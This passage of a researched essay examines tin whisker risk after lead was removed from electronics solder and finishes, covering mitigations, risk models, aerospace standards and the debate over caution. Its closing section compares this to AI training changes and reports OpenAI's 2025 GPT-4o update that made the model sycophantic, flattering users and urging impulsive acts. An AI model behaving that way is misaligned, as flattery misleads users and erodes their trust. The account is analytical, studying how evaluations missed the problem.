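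Murata also says it has shipped more than 2 trillion products without a failure caused by a whisker. Dividing three by that number would give an upper bound of about 1.5 failures per trillion products, but only if Murata would have heard about every failure. Hardly anyone investigates broken consumer products, and an engineer who finds a shorted capacitor may suspect a more familiar cause, such as a crack in the ceramic.

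The record is still impressive even if Murata heard about only a tiny fraction of failures. If customers correctly diagnosed and reported one whisker failure in a million, zero reports from 2,000 billion parts would put the upper bound at about 1.5 failures per million parts. The true reporting rate is unknown. Murata's statement covers parts used with both lead-free and tin-lead solder, and it doesn't give separate totals or the length of time the parts were in use. The shipments are good evidence that whisker failures are rare in ordinary products during their first years, but much weaker evidence about equipment that has to last for decades.

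### Parts that passed and later failed

GEIA-STD-0005-2A, an aerospace standard on whisker risk, mentions parts that passed JESD201 and later failed in service because of whiskers. Pecht and colleagues note that the standard describes most of these reports as unofficial and short on detail. It was also written with very little data comparing test results with performance in the field. The standard says that choosing tested parts does no harm and might reduce early failures, but it advises against extrapolating far beyond the length of the test.

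Whisker failures in parts whose finish passed a test are plausible, but the reports contain too little information to show how often they happen. To confirm one, an investigator would need to find the whisker and match the failed part to the finish and manufacturing process that passed. Estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how many parts with that finish are in service and for how long.

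## What has replaced lead's protection, and how well does it work?

No single measure now protects every part the way a few per cent of lead did. Manufacturers combine partial countermeasures, some of which reduce the stress in the tin, while others are meant to keep any whiskers that grow from reaching another conductor. The best long-term evidence is for coating the finished board, mainly because NASA has been monitoring one set of coated samples since 1998.

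### Treating the tin

The simplest change is to plate matte tin instead of bright tin. Matte tin has larger grains and usually less stress left over from plating. It does not prevent stress that arises later from bending, corrosion or the tin's reaction with copper, and the whiskers that fell from radio lids in 2003 came from matte tin. Results also vary by plater. iNEMI (2004) reported that finishes with similar countermeasures behaved very differently when plated under different conditions, so buyers still had to test them.

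Heating the part after plating removes some of the stress. Baking also forms an even layer of intermetallic that slows the later reaction with copper, and melting the tin destroys the plated grain structure. In iNEMI's historical data, whiskers on tin that had been melted or applied by hot dipping stayed below 100 µm. That is short enough for widely spaced terminals, but 100 µm is more than twice the 40 µm that the acceptance tests allow.

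Whiskers can still grow after assembly, although soldering also melts much of the finish and might be expected to make tin-plated parts safer. Meschter and Snugovsky (2015) tested this in *Tin Whisker Testing and Modeling*, a report for SERDP, a US Department of Defense research programme. They soldered commercial parts to boards with SAC305, the common tin-silver-copper alloy, and exposed the boards to temperature cycles or humid air. More than 120,000 whiskers grew on the uncoated boards. Where the solder was less than about 25 µm thick, some whiskers were over 100 µm long.

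Corrosion caused much of the growth in humid air. Tin oxide takes up 29% to 34% more space than the tin it replaces, so it squeezes the metal around it. Cleaning made a large difference in the milder humidity test, at 25 °C and 85% humidity. After 16,910 hours (about 23 months), clean parts on clean boards had no whiskers longer than 10 µm. Contaminated boards had the most growth, even though their contamination was within the industry's accepted limits. At 85 °C, even clean boards grew whiskers densely along the edges of the copper pads to which the terminals are soldered.

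Adding silver or bismuth to tin is meant to change the grains so that stress relaxes evenly, as lead does. Barr (2007), in *Mitigating and Preventing the Growth of Tin and Other Metal Whiskers*, says only that these metals may reduce whisker growth. The SERDP tests of SAC305, which contains 3% silver, are evidence against relying on silver. Bismuth can also weaken joints that contain traces of lead.

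Some additions make whisker growth much worse. Solder makers had considered adding cerium and other rare earth elements to help joints survive being dropped. Meschter and Snugovsky found whiskers on solder balls with only 0.01% cerium. Cerium and tin form a compound that oxidises readily, which releases loose tin and puts the surrounding metal under pressure.

### Keeping copper away from the tin

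A nickel layer under the tin keeps the tin from reacting with copper. Barr describes it as fairly effective. The large electronics buyers in iNEMI trusted it enough to accept small resistors and capacitors without whisker testing if the parts had matte tin over at least 2 µm of nickel and the supplier could show that it controlled its process.

Tests of tin plated over nickel have had mixed results. *Tin Whisker Risk Assessment of a Tin Surface Finished Connector*, published in SMT007 Magazine, reports about seven whiskers, on two of 14,580 terminals, for a connector with tin over nickel on copper. But in Panashchenko's temperature-cycling and damp-heat tests, the commercial samples with nickel grew the longest whiskers.

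Nickel can't prevent thermal stress, because the copper underneath still determines how much the terminal expands. This explains why whiskers could grow on the nickel samples but not why they grew longer there than on the samples without nickel. A nickel layer is probably most useful for equipment that stays dry and at a steady temperature, where the copper reaction is the main source of stress.

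### Removing the tin or putting lead back

Some component makers plate terminals with nickel, palladium and gold, so the finish has no tin to grow whiskers. But the solder on the board still contains tin, and it can spread up the terminal in a thin layer like those that grew long whiskers in the SERDP tests. Buyers can get this finish only if the component maker offers it.

An equipment maker that receives tin-plated parts can dip the terminals in molten tin-lead to replace the pure tin. But dipping a terminal right up to the component's body exposes the component to more heat, so a strip of the original tin may remain. Barr reproduces a NASA photograph of a terminal that had both a nickel layer and a tin-lead dip. Whiskers had grown on the part the dip did not reach.

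Ordinary soldering with tin-lead can have the same effect without a separate step if the solder flows over all the exposed tin. Full coverage is easier to achieve on a small chip resistor than on a long terminal, and the manufacturer has to check it for each type of part.

### Wider spacing

Spacing doesn't affect whisker growth, but fewer whiskers are long enough to cross a wider gap. The gap on a finished board can be much smaller than designed. On one chip in the SERDP tests, the design left 171 µm between copper pads. Etching the board reduced this to 109 µm, and solder bulging over the pad edges reduced it further to 60 µm. Spacing also gives little protection against loose whiskers.

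### Conformal coating

A conformal coating, a thin polymer layer over the finished board, can stop a whisker either as it tries to break out through the coating above it or when it reaches the coating on the next conductor. Kadesch and Brusse cite calculations that a whisker would buckle before it could pierce the coating on the next conductor. The coating also keeps loose whiskers off the metal. Equipment makers like the method because they can apply it themselves, whatever finish the component maker chose.

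NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and Boeing both tested coatings on bright tin over brass:

| Trial | Coating thickness | Conditions | Did whiskers get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | About 50 µm | Office storage for 23 years | Not at full thickness, but some did where the coating was thinner |
| Boeing, first trial | 15–38 µm and 99–152 µm | 50 °C and 50% humidity for 336 days | Only through the thinner coatings |
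| Boeing, second trial | About 25 µm and 75 µm; 10–13 µm for one coating | Room conditions for 401 days, then 25 °C and 97% humidity for 347 days | Yes, through all six coatings |

The NASA trial used the brass strips from its 1998 growth experiment, which were half-coated with a polyurethane widely used on spacecraft. The coating slowed the whiskers' growth but did not prevent them from starting. After four months, the coated halves had four to five times as many nodules as the bare halves, though the numbers were about equal after a year. After two and a half years, the longest whisker on bare tin was about 2 mm long, while those under the coating had reached about 0.05 mm.

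By then one whisker had come through a spot where the coating was only about 6 µm thick, and Kadesch and Brusse expected others to break through the full 50 µm eventually. *Long-Term Tin Whisker Risk Mitigation using a Conformal Coating* (Epp Schmidt, Brusse and colleagues, 2023) reported that none had yet broken through the full thickness. One trapped whisker was 34.5 µm tall and had lifted the coating's surface by 6.3 µm, but 17.2 µm of coating still covered it. The researchers re-examined only two of the 14 strips, at 30 chosen spots, so they could have missed a rare whisker that had broken through.

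Boeing's coating trials were less encouraging. *Evaluation of Conformal Coatings as a Tin Whisker Mitigation Strategy* (Woodrow and Ledbury, 2005) suggested that a thick enough coating would contain the whiskers. *Part II* (2006) covered three urethane-acrylic blends, a silicone, an acrylic and parylene, a polymer that condenses onto the part from a vapour. The acrylic did worst and one of the urethane-acrylics did best. Strength didn't predict the ranking, since parylene was stronger and stiffer than the best coating.

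Humidity probably caused the difference between Boeing's two trials, as it could have produced larger growths or weakened the coatings. Woodrow and Ledbury also found a crust of tin, tin oxide and zinc oxide on top of many growths. The zinc must have come from the brass, so the trial may exaggerate the danger for copper terminals. *Long-term thermal aging of parylene conformal coatings under high humidity* cites a test in which 12.7 µm of parylene over tin-plated copper showed no whisker activity in five and a half years at 50 °C and 50% humidity.

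Many of the whiskers that got through the coating in Boeing's humid trial seem to have done so where it was thin, and real components have many thin spots. Liquid coatings pull away from sharp corners. Meschter and Snugovsky found coating as thin as 0.3 µm at the corners of terminals and about 450 µm thick where it had pooled beside the component's body. Spray also doesn't easily reach behind closely spaced terminals. On one chip, it covered the three pads nearest a corner but none from the fourth onwards.

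Britain's National Physical Laboratory ran coated circuits under voltage to see when they would fail. Starkey (2016), in *Tin Whisker Mitigation Methodologies*, reports that most failures on the laboratory's flat test plates occurred at the edges, where the coating was thin. Uncoated boards had extensive whiskers before the coated ones showed any. But some shorts occurred where two whiskers met in the gap, and others where a whisker grew out through the coating in one place and back in through it in another. The prediction that whiskers always buckle at the second layer of coating is therefore too optimistic.

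Coating is still the most useful measure for an equipment maker that can't choose its finishes. It is much more dependable indoors than in constant damp. An average thickness of 50 µm doesn't protect corners that have almost no coating.

### Calculating the risk of a short

To decide which measures a circuit needs, engineers can estimate how many shorts to expect. Meschter and Snugovsky's SERDP report includes a model for this, and CALCE's *Whisker Risk Model Spreadsheet User Guide* (2016), from a reliability research centre at the University of Maryland, explains how to use it. The expected number of shorts on a component is

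$$N = G\,\rho\,A\,V\,P_B\,P_S$$

- G is the number of gaps between neighbouring terminals.
- ρ is the number of whiskers per square millimetre.
- A is the area of tin beside each gap.
- V, the view factor, is the share of whiskers that point towards the other conductor.
- P_B is the probability that such a whisker is long enough to reach it.
- P_S is the probability that a whisker that touches will conduct at the circuit's voltage.

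The researchers found V by simulating a million endlessly long whiskers growing from random points at random angles and counting the share that hit the neighbouring terminal. The hits also gave them the distribution of distances. A whisker that grows straight across has the shortest path, while one that sets off at a slant or from the far end of a terminal has to grow further. P_B combines these distances with the lengths of the whiskers:

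$$P_B = \int_0^\infty f(s)\,\bigl[1 - F(s)\bigr]\,ds$$

Here f(s) describes how common each distance s is, and 1 − F(s) is the share of whiskers longer than s.

As an example, take a chip with 100 gaps on a 5-volt circuit. Assume 10 whiskers per square millimetre, 0.5 square millimetres of tin beside each gap and a view factor of 0.2. That makes five whiskers per gap, one of which points the right way. Assume also that whisker lengths are lognormal with a median of 50 µm and a spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.8, and that there are only three possible distances:

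| Distance to cross (assumed) | Share of paths (assumed) | Share of whiskers longer than this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mm | 50% | 4.2% |
| 0.4 mm | 30% | 0.47% |
| 0.8 mm | 20% | 0.03% |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives a P_B of about 2.2%, so with 100 gaps, about 2.2 whiskers would reach their neighbours. The model's P_S at 5 volts is 41%, based on Courey and colleagues' measurements of breakdown voltage. The expected number of shorts is therefore about 0.9, and the probability of at least one is about 60%.

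Doubling every distance would cut the expected number to about 0.1, while doubling the median whisker length would raise it to about 4.6. The designer can control the distances, but nobody can reliably predict the lengths. Meschter and Snugovsky call the link between whisker length and years of service the largest unknown in the analysis.

Their example is a chip with 128 terminals at 3.3 volts, with whisker lengths taken from the test at 85 °C and 85% humidity. They calculate 2.40 shorts without a coating and 0.86 with a typical uneven spray coating, which they rate as 40% effective. These figures seem to contain a mistake, because a coating that is 40% effective should leave 60% of the shorts, and 0.86 is only 36% of 2.40. The pad calculation uses the same value for the area as for the view factor. With the pad area given elsewhere in the report, the results are about 0.92 shorts without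 the coating and 0.55 with it.

Almost all of these shorts come from the pads, where the gaps are smallest. If the pads are also fully protected, the model predicts only about one short per 10 million chips. That number depends on the whiskers on the terminals varying little in length, as they did after 4,000 hours in the test chamber. Their median length was 55 µm, and practically none would be long enough to cross the 220 µm between terminals. The same report gives a length distribution for a specimen that B. D. Dunn had kept for about 15 years. Its median was similar, about 62 µm, but the lengths varied far more, and about 7% would be longer than 220 µm.

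The model is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting a failure rate. It can show that the pads need attention first even if the whisker lengths aren't exactly right.

### Control levels for aerospace and defence

The main standard for applying these measures is GEIA-STD-0005-2, first issued in June 2006 and now published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It sets five control levels. Circuits Assembly's *New Standards on Tin Whisker Mitigation* describes the lowest and Starkey the three strictest, while IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2012), an international version of the standard, sets out which checks apply:

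| Level | Approach to tin | Checks on incoming parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No restrictions | None specified |
| 2A | Lightest of the controlled levels | No sampling plan required |
| 2B | Tin allowed, with risks managed mainly through countermeasures and design rules | Samples |
| 2C | More avoidance of tin and less reliance on countermeasures | Samples |
| 3 | Complete avoidance | Every lot |

The organisation responsible for the design normally chooses the level in consultation with the customer, as the standard doesn't assign one to each type of product. Starkey reports that military customers typically expect at least 2B and more often 2C. Level 3 amounts to the same policy as the European space standards' ban on pure tin.

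IEC explains why the choice depends on how the equipment will be used as well as what it contains. In a system that is always on, whiskers may cause shorts one at a time as they form, perhaps with only brief disturbances. The same circuit board in a stored missile could grow many long whiskers over the years without any sign of trouble, and they would all cause shorts at launch.

For levels 2B and 2C, IEC lists hard potting (filling the space around the parts with solid resin), physical barriers, coatings, tin-lead soldering with proven coverage, and analysis of the circuit and design. The list omits matte tin, baking and nickel layers. Starkey describes the same shift, with standards coming to rely less on the material and processing of the finish and more on barriers, refinished terminals and spacing rules. Given the test results, this shift seems right, since an equipment maker can inspect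 a coating or measure a gap but can't see the stress in a finish.

SAE issued a revised tin whisker standard, GEIA-STD-0005-2B, on 2 December 2025. The "2B" in the designation identifies the edition, not control level 2B. The previous edition covered documenting the steps taken against lead-free tin finishes. SAE International's *Standard for Mitigating the Effects of Tin Whiskers* (2025) also covers performing those steps, and its scope now names mechanical hardware on or near electronics. This is a sensible addition because a tin-plated bracket or shield can shed whiskers onto a circuit whose components all contain lead.

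These rules mostly apply before equipment goes into service. On 13 July 2026 SAE added guidance for people who have already found whiskers. *Risk Assessment after Tin Whisker Observation* (2026), also known as ARP7505, is a recommended practice for judging how much danger the whiskers pose in aerospace, defence and other high-reliability products. The owner may then have to choose between replacing the part, coating it, inspecting it regularly and, as Barr puts it, living with the risk.

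The risk is easier to calculate once an inspector has found whiskers and can measure their number and lengths instead of assuming them. But whiskers can keep growing after the inspection, so equipment judged safe still needs a date for its next assessment.

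## How much harm has the change done, and was the caution justified?

Twenty years after the ban took effect, the mass failures some engineers predicted have not appeared in consumer electronics. This is good evidence that whiskers rarely disable products people keep for only a few years, but much weaker evidence about satellites, missiles and power stations, whose equipment has to work for decades. Specialists still disagree about how much protection that equipment needs.

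### What people predicted

Johnson (2007), an engineer who taught courses on high-speed circuits, said in *Rollback the Lead-Free Initiative* that the industry was heading for a "train wreck of immense proportions." Johnson admitted to being no expert in manufacturing, and added that nobody would know for several years how severe the problem was. According to *Doctoral student unravels 'tin whisker' mystery* (2012), a University of South Carolina news release, some observers still thought that miniature devices built after the ban would eventually start "failing en masse."

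These forecasts were wrong for consumer products. Most telephones and computers built around 2007 have gone out of use without any known wave of whisker failures. Chen, Osterman and colleagues call the change to tin-silver-copper solder successful after more than fifteen years of high-volume production.

The University of Maryland's reliability centre, CALCE, made a narrower forecast in an undated alert, apparently from around the time of the changeover. It warned makers of high-reliability electronics that "serious consequences are inevitable" unless someone quickly paid for research into countermeasures. The record of consumer electronics doesn't test this forecast, because much of the high-reliability equipment kept tin-lead or gained extra protection.

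Hewlett-Packard and EICTA were more careful in 2008, when they asked to keep the fine-pitch exemption until there were 7 to 10 years of field experience. There is now twice that much experience with consumer electronics, but far less with the long-lived products that most worried the two applicants.

### The argument for relaxing the rules

In 2025 four engineers, three of them from CALCE, argued that aerospace and defence companies had become too cautious. Pecht and colleagues call the main aerospace standard on whiskers "ultra-conservative" and not cost-effective. They think most electronics need few or no controls on tin. For medical, aerospace and defence equipment, they recommend using parts that have passed JESD201, the industry's acceptance test, and adding conformal coating and other countermeasures where the risk is higher.

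Their main evidence is that consumers have used equipment with lead-free finishes and solder for more than 20 years without whiskers becoming a recognised cause of failure. They put the risk for a representative computer motherboard below 0.03%, and expect worn connectors or cracked solder joints to cause trouble first. They add that car makers need parts to last at least 10 years and the oil and gas industry needs 20, yet both buy ordinary components with pure tin finishes and don't seem to regard whiskers as a major concern.

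The consumer record shows that whisker failures are uncommon, but a fairly large number could still go unnoticed because few people investigate a dead computer. If whiskers disabled 0.03% of 100 million computers, 30,000 machines would fail, spread over several years and many countries.

Cars and gas equipment are better evidence about long service, since they last longer and often work in harsh conditions. But Pecht and colleagues give no failure counts for either industry, and an industry's lack of concern doesn't show how often its parts fail. JESD201 was published in March 2006, so no part accepted under it could have completed a 20-year service life when the paper came out in July 2025. The paper also mentions more than 10 years of good experience with a tin-silver solder in cars and gas wells, which is reassuring about the solder, but most harmful whiskers grow from plated finishes.

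Pecht and colleagues also point out that avoiding tin has its own risks. An equipment maker that can't buy leaded parts has to convert lead-free ones. Dipping the terminals in tin-lead heats the part above the melting point of its finish one more time, and replacing the solder balls under a chip does so at least twice. Most parts tolerate the heat, but workers can damage them in handling. According to the paper, using lead-free parts unaltered can cut costs by up to a factor of ten and gives a more reliable product.

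The claim about reliability is plausible, but the paper gives no defect rate for converted parts to support it. The argument also depends heavily on the 0.03% figure for whisker failures. If whiskers would disable only 3 boards in 10,000, conversion would do more harm than good once it caused more than 3 extra failures in 10,000. If the whisker risk is several per cent, conversion could cause many more defects and still be worthwhile.

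### Where the 0.03% comes from

The 0.03% figure comes from a simulation, not a count of failed computers. Pecht and colleagues cite *Risk Assessment of Transition to Lead-free Electronics Assembly* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper from CALCE. It uses the centre's software, CalcePWA, to compare tin-lead solder with the lead-free alloy SAC305 under temperature cycling and vibration, and to assess the risk from whiskers. Only members of CALCE's industrial consortium have access to the full paper. Neither its public abstract nor the 2025 paper gives the number of years the figure covers or the whisker lengths and finishes it assumes.

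The number of years could make an enormous difference, judging by an earlier CALCE model. Fang, Mathew, Osterman and Pecht, writing for I-Connect007, measured whiskers on matte tin plated over copper. They baked the samples for an hour at 150 °C, kept them in damp heat for two weeks, and then monitored them for 18 months in an ordinary room. They extrapolated the growth in whisker length and density to later years. A simulation then generated random whiskers and counted those long enough, and at the right angle, to reach the next conductor.

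For an industrial circuit board with 193 components, the model gave a failure risk of 0.05% over 15 years and 4% over 20 years, so the risk rose 80-fold in the last five years. This was probably because the longest whiskers had grown enough to reach across gaps that almost none could cross before. A figure of 0.03% could therefore be reassuring for a computer that lasts five years without ruling out a serious risk after 25 years.

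Some of the model's assumptions exaggerated the risk. It treated every terminal as tin directly on copper, without a nickel layer, and counted any contact between a whisker and another conductor as a failure, although the oxide on a whisker often stops it from conducting. It also extrapolated from 18 months of data to 20 years, more than 13 times as long, which could have made the estimate too high or too low. These results don't show that 0.03% is wrong, because Pandian and colleagues may have used different data or a revised model, but they are a reason not to apply that figure to a satellite without knowing the assumptions behind it.

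One engineer's experience suggests that such models can also be far too pessimistic. The blog post *Tin Whisker Risk Assessment Software Review* (2012) describes entering the details of a real electronic module into a CALCE calculator, which predicted that 88% of the modules would fail within five years. The modules had already been in use for that long with no known whisker failures, and the engineer found no whiskers on those examined. For one chip with 204 terminals, the calculator gave a 1.05% chance of a short between each pair of neighbouring terminals, which amounts to an 88% chance of at least one short across about 200 gaps.

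The blog is anonymous and doesn't give the number of modules in use, so it is weak evidence about the failure rate. But it agrees with other signs that the models' predictions depend heavily on the user's assumptions. In the connector study published in SMT007 Magazine, the researchers saw only a few short whiskers, and the predicted risk was less than one short circuit per trillion connectors. With whiskers ten times as long, it rose to about one in a million. With whiskers both much longer and much denser, nearly every connector was predicted to fail.

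The risk to a system also grows with the number of boards. Suppose a system has 200 boards and each has a 0.03% chance of a whisker failure over its life. The chance that at least one fails is about 6%. If the risk per board is 4%, at least one failure is almost certain. Backup units can keep a system working after a failure, but someone still has to make the repair, which isn't possible on a spacecraft.

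### Equipment that has to last for decades

Engineers in aerospace and defence have several reasons not to rely on the consumer record, the most important being how long their equipment must last. According to ACI Technologies (2016), military systems routinely stay in service for 30 to 40 years, while commercial products last closer to three on average. Most consumer products are therefore discarded before a slow-growing whisker could cross a typical gap. Their record is evidence that they are fairly safe for their short lives, but it provides almost no evidence about the following three decades.

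In at least one clear case, a tin whisker caused a failure that a shorter-lived product would have avoided. NASA describes a circuit used by electric utilities that failed in about 2002, more than 20 years after assembly. The whisker had crossed a gap of roughly 0.75 to 1 mm between two terminals of a chip and caused a lasting short. Investigators found many more whiskers on all the chip's terminals. One case can't give a failure rate, and the part was made long before the ban, but it shows that a tin-plated part can still fail after 20 years without trouble.

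The same circuit ran for only a few hours a month, during tests, so its whiskers grew mostly while the power was off, like those in a stored missile. Consumer electronics provide little evidence about this kind of use, because people seldom depend on a device they switch on after fifteen years in a drawer.

Spaceflight adds the danger of vapour arcs, which last longer in a vacuum. The few tests of lead-free boards in orbit have been short. *NASA-DoD Lead-Free Electronics Project* (Greene, 2011) describes boards that operated for about 17 months on the International Space Station. Whiskers grew on lead-free parts attached with tin-lead solder, but none came through the boards' coating. Greene gives the length of only one, which was 18 µm. The result is encouraging for the coating, but 17 months is a small part of a satellite's working life.

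The cost of a failure also affects how much protection is worth buying. Pecht and colleagues accept that losing an airliner or satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion, and that this may justify the strictest controls. Suppose one failed board would destroy a $500 million satellite. The expected loss is $150,000 if the risk of that failure is 0.03%, and $20 million if it is 4%. An operator might reasonably pay to convert parts to tin-lead in the second case but not in the first.

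In practice, the two sides are closer than the criticism of the standard suggests. Pecht and colleagues gathered from conversations with people in the industry that aerospace and defence programmes most often use control level 2B, which allows tin with countermeasures. They recommend roughly the same for riskier equipment. The two sides disagree mainly over the stricter levels, 2C and 3, which Pecht and colleagues say are most common for spacecraft and missiles. Tested parts under a good coating seem reasonable for an aircraft computer that technicians can inspect and replace. But the case for caution is still strong for satellites and stored missiles, because the evidence from consumer products and cars doesn't cover the conditions in space or long-term storage.

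### A small hazard or good countermeasures?

A low failure rate could mean that tin finishes were never very dangerous in ordinary products, or that manufacturers made them safer. Pecht and colleagues say that consumer electronics companies don't deliberately take measures against whiskers, which might suggest that the hazard is small even without protection.

But the same paper lists ten manufacturers of small components that do take precautions, including Murata, TDK, Vishay and Panasonic. Most use matte tin, and several put nickel under the tin or add other metals to it. KEMET says it also plates slowly and dries its capacitors at 150 °C for an hour, which relieves stress. A company that buys these parts for a television gets some protection without asking for it, as earlier buyers did from lead. The consumer record is therefore evidence about treated tin over a few years of use, not about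 untreated bright tin.

Long whiskers do grow in ordinary products. CALCE's *What's Inside Your PC?* reports whiskers on the metal housings of USB ports in computers and monitors made in about 2003, including one 0.9 mm long in a monitor. A whisker of that length could easily bridge the terminals of many chips, but it does no harm if there is nothing for it to touch. So the low failure rate must be partly due to where whiskers grow and how far apart the conductors are.

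Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. The short life of consumer products is probably one of the largest, because it limits the length of whiskers on every kind of finish. To measure how much the countermeasures help, researchers would need to follow large numbers of similar products with and without them and examine the ones that failed, but manufacturers now have little reason to sell unprotected versions. A more practical approach would be to inspect old equipment from cars, factories and gas installations before it is scrapped, including equipment that still works. This would show how whiskers grow over 10 or 20 years without depending on owners to report failures.

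While this remains unknown, it would be risky to treat the rarity of failures as a reason to drop the countermeasures. The early warnings exaggerated the danger to consumer products, but they may have helped persuade component makers to develop better finishes. If so, the caution looks excessive now partly because it helped prevent failures.

### Solder joints

Removing lead also changed the solder itself, with mixed results. The NASA and Defense Department project that Greene describes built 193 test boards with tin-lead and lead-free solders. Under strong vibration, the lead-free joints were less reliable than the tin-lead ones for many types of component. Tin-lead also did better in many cases when the researchers repeatedly cooled the boards to −55 °C and heated them to 125 °C. In mechanical shock tests, the fully lead-free combinations generally performed as well as tin-lead or better.

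Mixing lead-free and tin-lead solder can be worse than using either alone. Greene shows a chip with lead-free solder balls that was assembled by a normal tin-lead process and failed in fewer than 150 temperature cycles. Greene warns that ordinary screening might miss such a defect. This risk falls mainly on companies that still use tin-lead solder but have to buy lead-free parts. Tin-rich solder can also suffer from tin pest, a change in the metal's structure that may turn it to powder in the cold. *An Examination of the Tin Pest Phenomenon Over a 10-Year Period* (Hillman, Wilcoxon and Wieland, 2022) links the renewed interest in tin pest to RoHS.

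### What removing lead achieved

The ban applied to a large amount of lead. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Lead-Free Solder Partnership*, the world used more than 176 million pounds (about 80,000 tonnes) of tin-lead solder a year before the change. If all of it was the classic alloy with 37% lead, it contained nearly 30,000 tonnes of lead.

The most detailed comparison of the alternatives is by Geibig and Socolof (2005), in *Solders in Electronics*, a life-cycle assessment that EPA funded. They added up the environmental effects of each solder from mining to disposal, in 16 categories. To compare like with like, they used the same volume of every solder, 1,000 cubic centimetres, because a joint needs about the same volume whatever the alloy. The summary posted by EPA (2015) includes these results for solder paste:

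| Category | Tin-lead | Tin-silver-copper |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use (megajoules) | 12,500 | 13,600 |
| Global warming (kg of CO2 equivalent) | 817 | 873 |
| Acidification (kg of SO2 equivalent) | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Landfill space (cubic metres) | 0.0028 | 0.0162 |
| Toxicity to workers, excluding cancer (score) | 560,000 | 8,120 |
| Toxicity to the public, excluding cancer (score) | 88,000 | 10,500 |
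| Toxicity to aquatic life (score) | 1,270 | 36 |

Of the four pastes, tin-silver-copper had the highest impact in ten categories and tin-lead in six. Johnson used the study to argue that lead-free solder was worse for the environment, while conceding that tin-lead was more toxic. But counting categories doesn't show the size of the differences. In the five categories Johnson listed, including energy use and global warming, tin-silver-copper was 7% to 26% worse. In the three toxicity categories in the table, tin-lead was about 8 to 69 times worse.

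Much of the disadvantage of tin-silver-copper came from mining and refining silver, and the data on silver were uncertain. When the researchers substituted another database, tin-lead paste had the highest impact in 14 categories and tin-silver-copper in only one. They kept the original data for their main results because they thought those data were good and couldn't verify the alternative. Among the solders sold in bars, tin-copper, which contains no silver, had a lower impact than tin-lead in 11 of the 16 categories, and its score for toxicity to the public was about 180 times lower.

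The toxicity scores weight the amount of each substance by how poisonous it is. They don't count illnesses or measure how much lead people absorb. The score for workers, for example, depends largely on how much solder they use, so it doesn't show how well gloves and ventilation protect them.

The toxicity scores for the public and aquatic life depend mostly on lead that leaches out of landfills. The researchers estimated this with a standard test that uses acetic acid, which dissolves lead readily, so real landfills may release less. They therefore repeated the calculation with almost no leaching. Tin-lead still scored at least 2.5 times as high as any other solder for the public and about ten times as high for aquatic life. Tin-lead is therefore the more toxic solder in both calculations, though the size of the difference depends on the leaching estimate.

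The study concentrated on electronics discarded in the United States, so it is a poor guide to the scrapyards in Ghana, China and India that helped motivate European law. Burning circuit boards in the open exposes people to lead much more directly than burying them in a managed landfill. The ban probably benefits health most in such places, but the benefit is hard to isolate because leaded equipment continued to reach scrapyards for years after 2006, and old batteries and television tubes release lead there too. If lead levels in recyclers' blood fell, that alone would not show how much the change of solder had helped.

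Most of the lead was in the solder, so most of the benefit must come from removing it there, whereas most of the whisker risk comes from the finish. Gensch and colleagues gave a figure of 0.1 to 1 mg of lead per component, so a trillion leaded components would contain 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Matching the lead in the solder would take at least 30 trillion of them a year. A law that banned lead in solder but allowed about 3% in finishes could therefore have removed nearly all the lead while keeping much of the protection against whiskers. Recyclers would still have had a little lead to deal with, and component makers would have had to keep their tin-lead plating lines. The exemption for fine-pitch components was a limited version of this approach.

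## What does the case show about changing how AI systems are trained or built?

The change from tin-lead to pure tin suggests that developers who change how they train or build a model can lose a protection that nobody designed or fully understands, and that their old test results may no longer apply. The case doesn't show that such changes usually end badly, since the widespread failures some engineers predicted in consumer electronics never appeared.

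The AI systems here are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which is called pretraining. They then adjust its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning (RL), which involves scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The training regime is the data, objectives and feedback developers use, and the order in which they use them. The architecture is the structure of the model's computation, as distinct from what the model learns.

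### The argument in steps

For tin, the argument runs as follows:

1. Finishes with a few per cent of lead rarely grew dangerous whiskers. Engineers had good evidence for this but couldn't fully explain it.
2. Legislators removed the lead to make waste less toxic, which had nothing to do with whiskers.
3. Decades of tests and service with tin-lead were therefore poor evidence about whiskers on pure tin.
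4. New tests couldn't quickly replace that experience, because nobody could convert time in a test chamber into years of use.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose some feature of a model's training or architecture prevents a harmful behaviour, and developers change that feature to make the model cheaper, more capable or more popular. The old evidence then no longer shows that the model is safe in that respect, though the new model may be just as safe or safer.

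This argument doesn't count against every change, because old evidence still applies when a change leaves the cause of the protection alone. Printing a circuit board in a different colour doesn't affect whiskers, whereas removing lead changes the shape of the grains in the tin. Engineers need at least a rough idea of what the protection depends on to tell the two kinds of change apart. The less they know about that, the more changes they have to treat as suspect.

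Engineers had known about tin whiskers since the 1940s and had known since the 1950s that lead suppressed them. Hewlett-Packard warned the European Commission before the ban took effect. Engineers also knew which equipment was most at risk, but not how large the risk would be without lead. The case is therefore a useful precedent for AI hazards that researchers have already described, but it offers very little guidance on hazards nobody has thought of.

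One case also cannot show how often changes remove a protection. Electronics manufacturers have replaced many materials since 1950, and people study this replacement because it turned out to matter.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

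The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose a scoring system gives a candid answer 10 points more than a flattering one, and two changes each cut this lead by 6 points. Testing each change separately would miss the problem, because the candid answer would still lead by 4 points. With both changes, the flattering answer would lead by 2 points, and training would then push the model towards flattery.

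OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no specific test for it in its release process.

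This closely resembles the tin case. OpenAI knew of the hazard but, while pursuing other goals, weakened something in the old training regime that had limited it. But the tests failed for different reasons. Whisker tests are too short and cover too few parts, so a larger sample would help. OpenAI's trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a trial with ten times as many users would probably have given the same misleading result.

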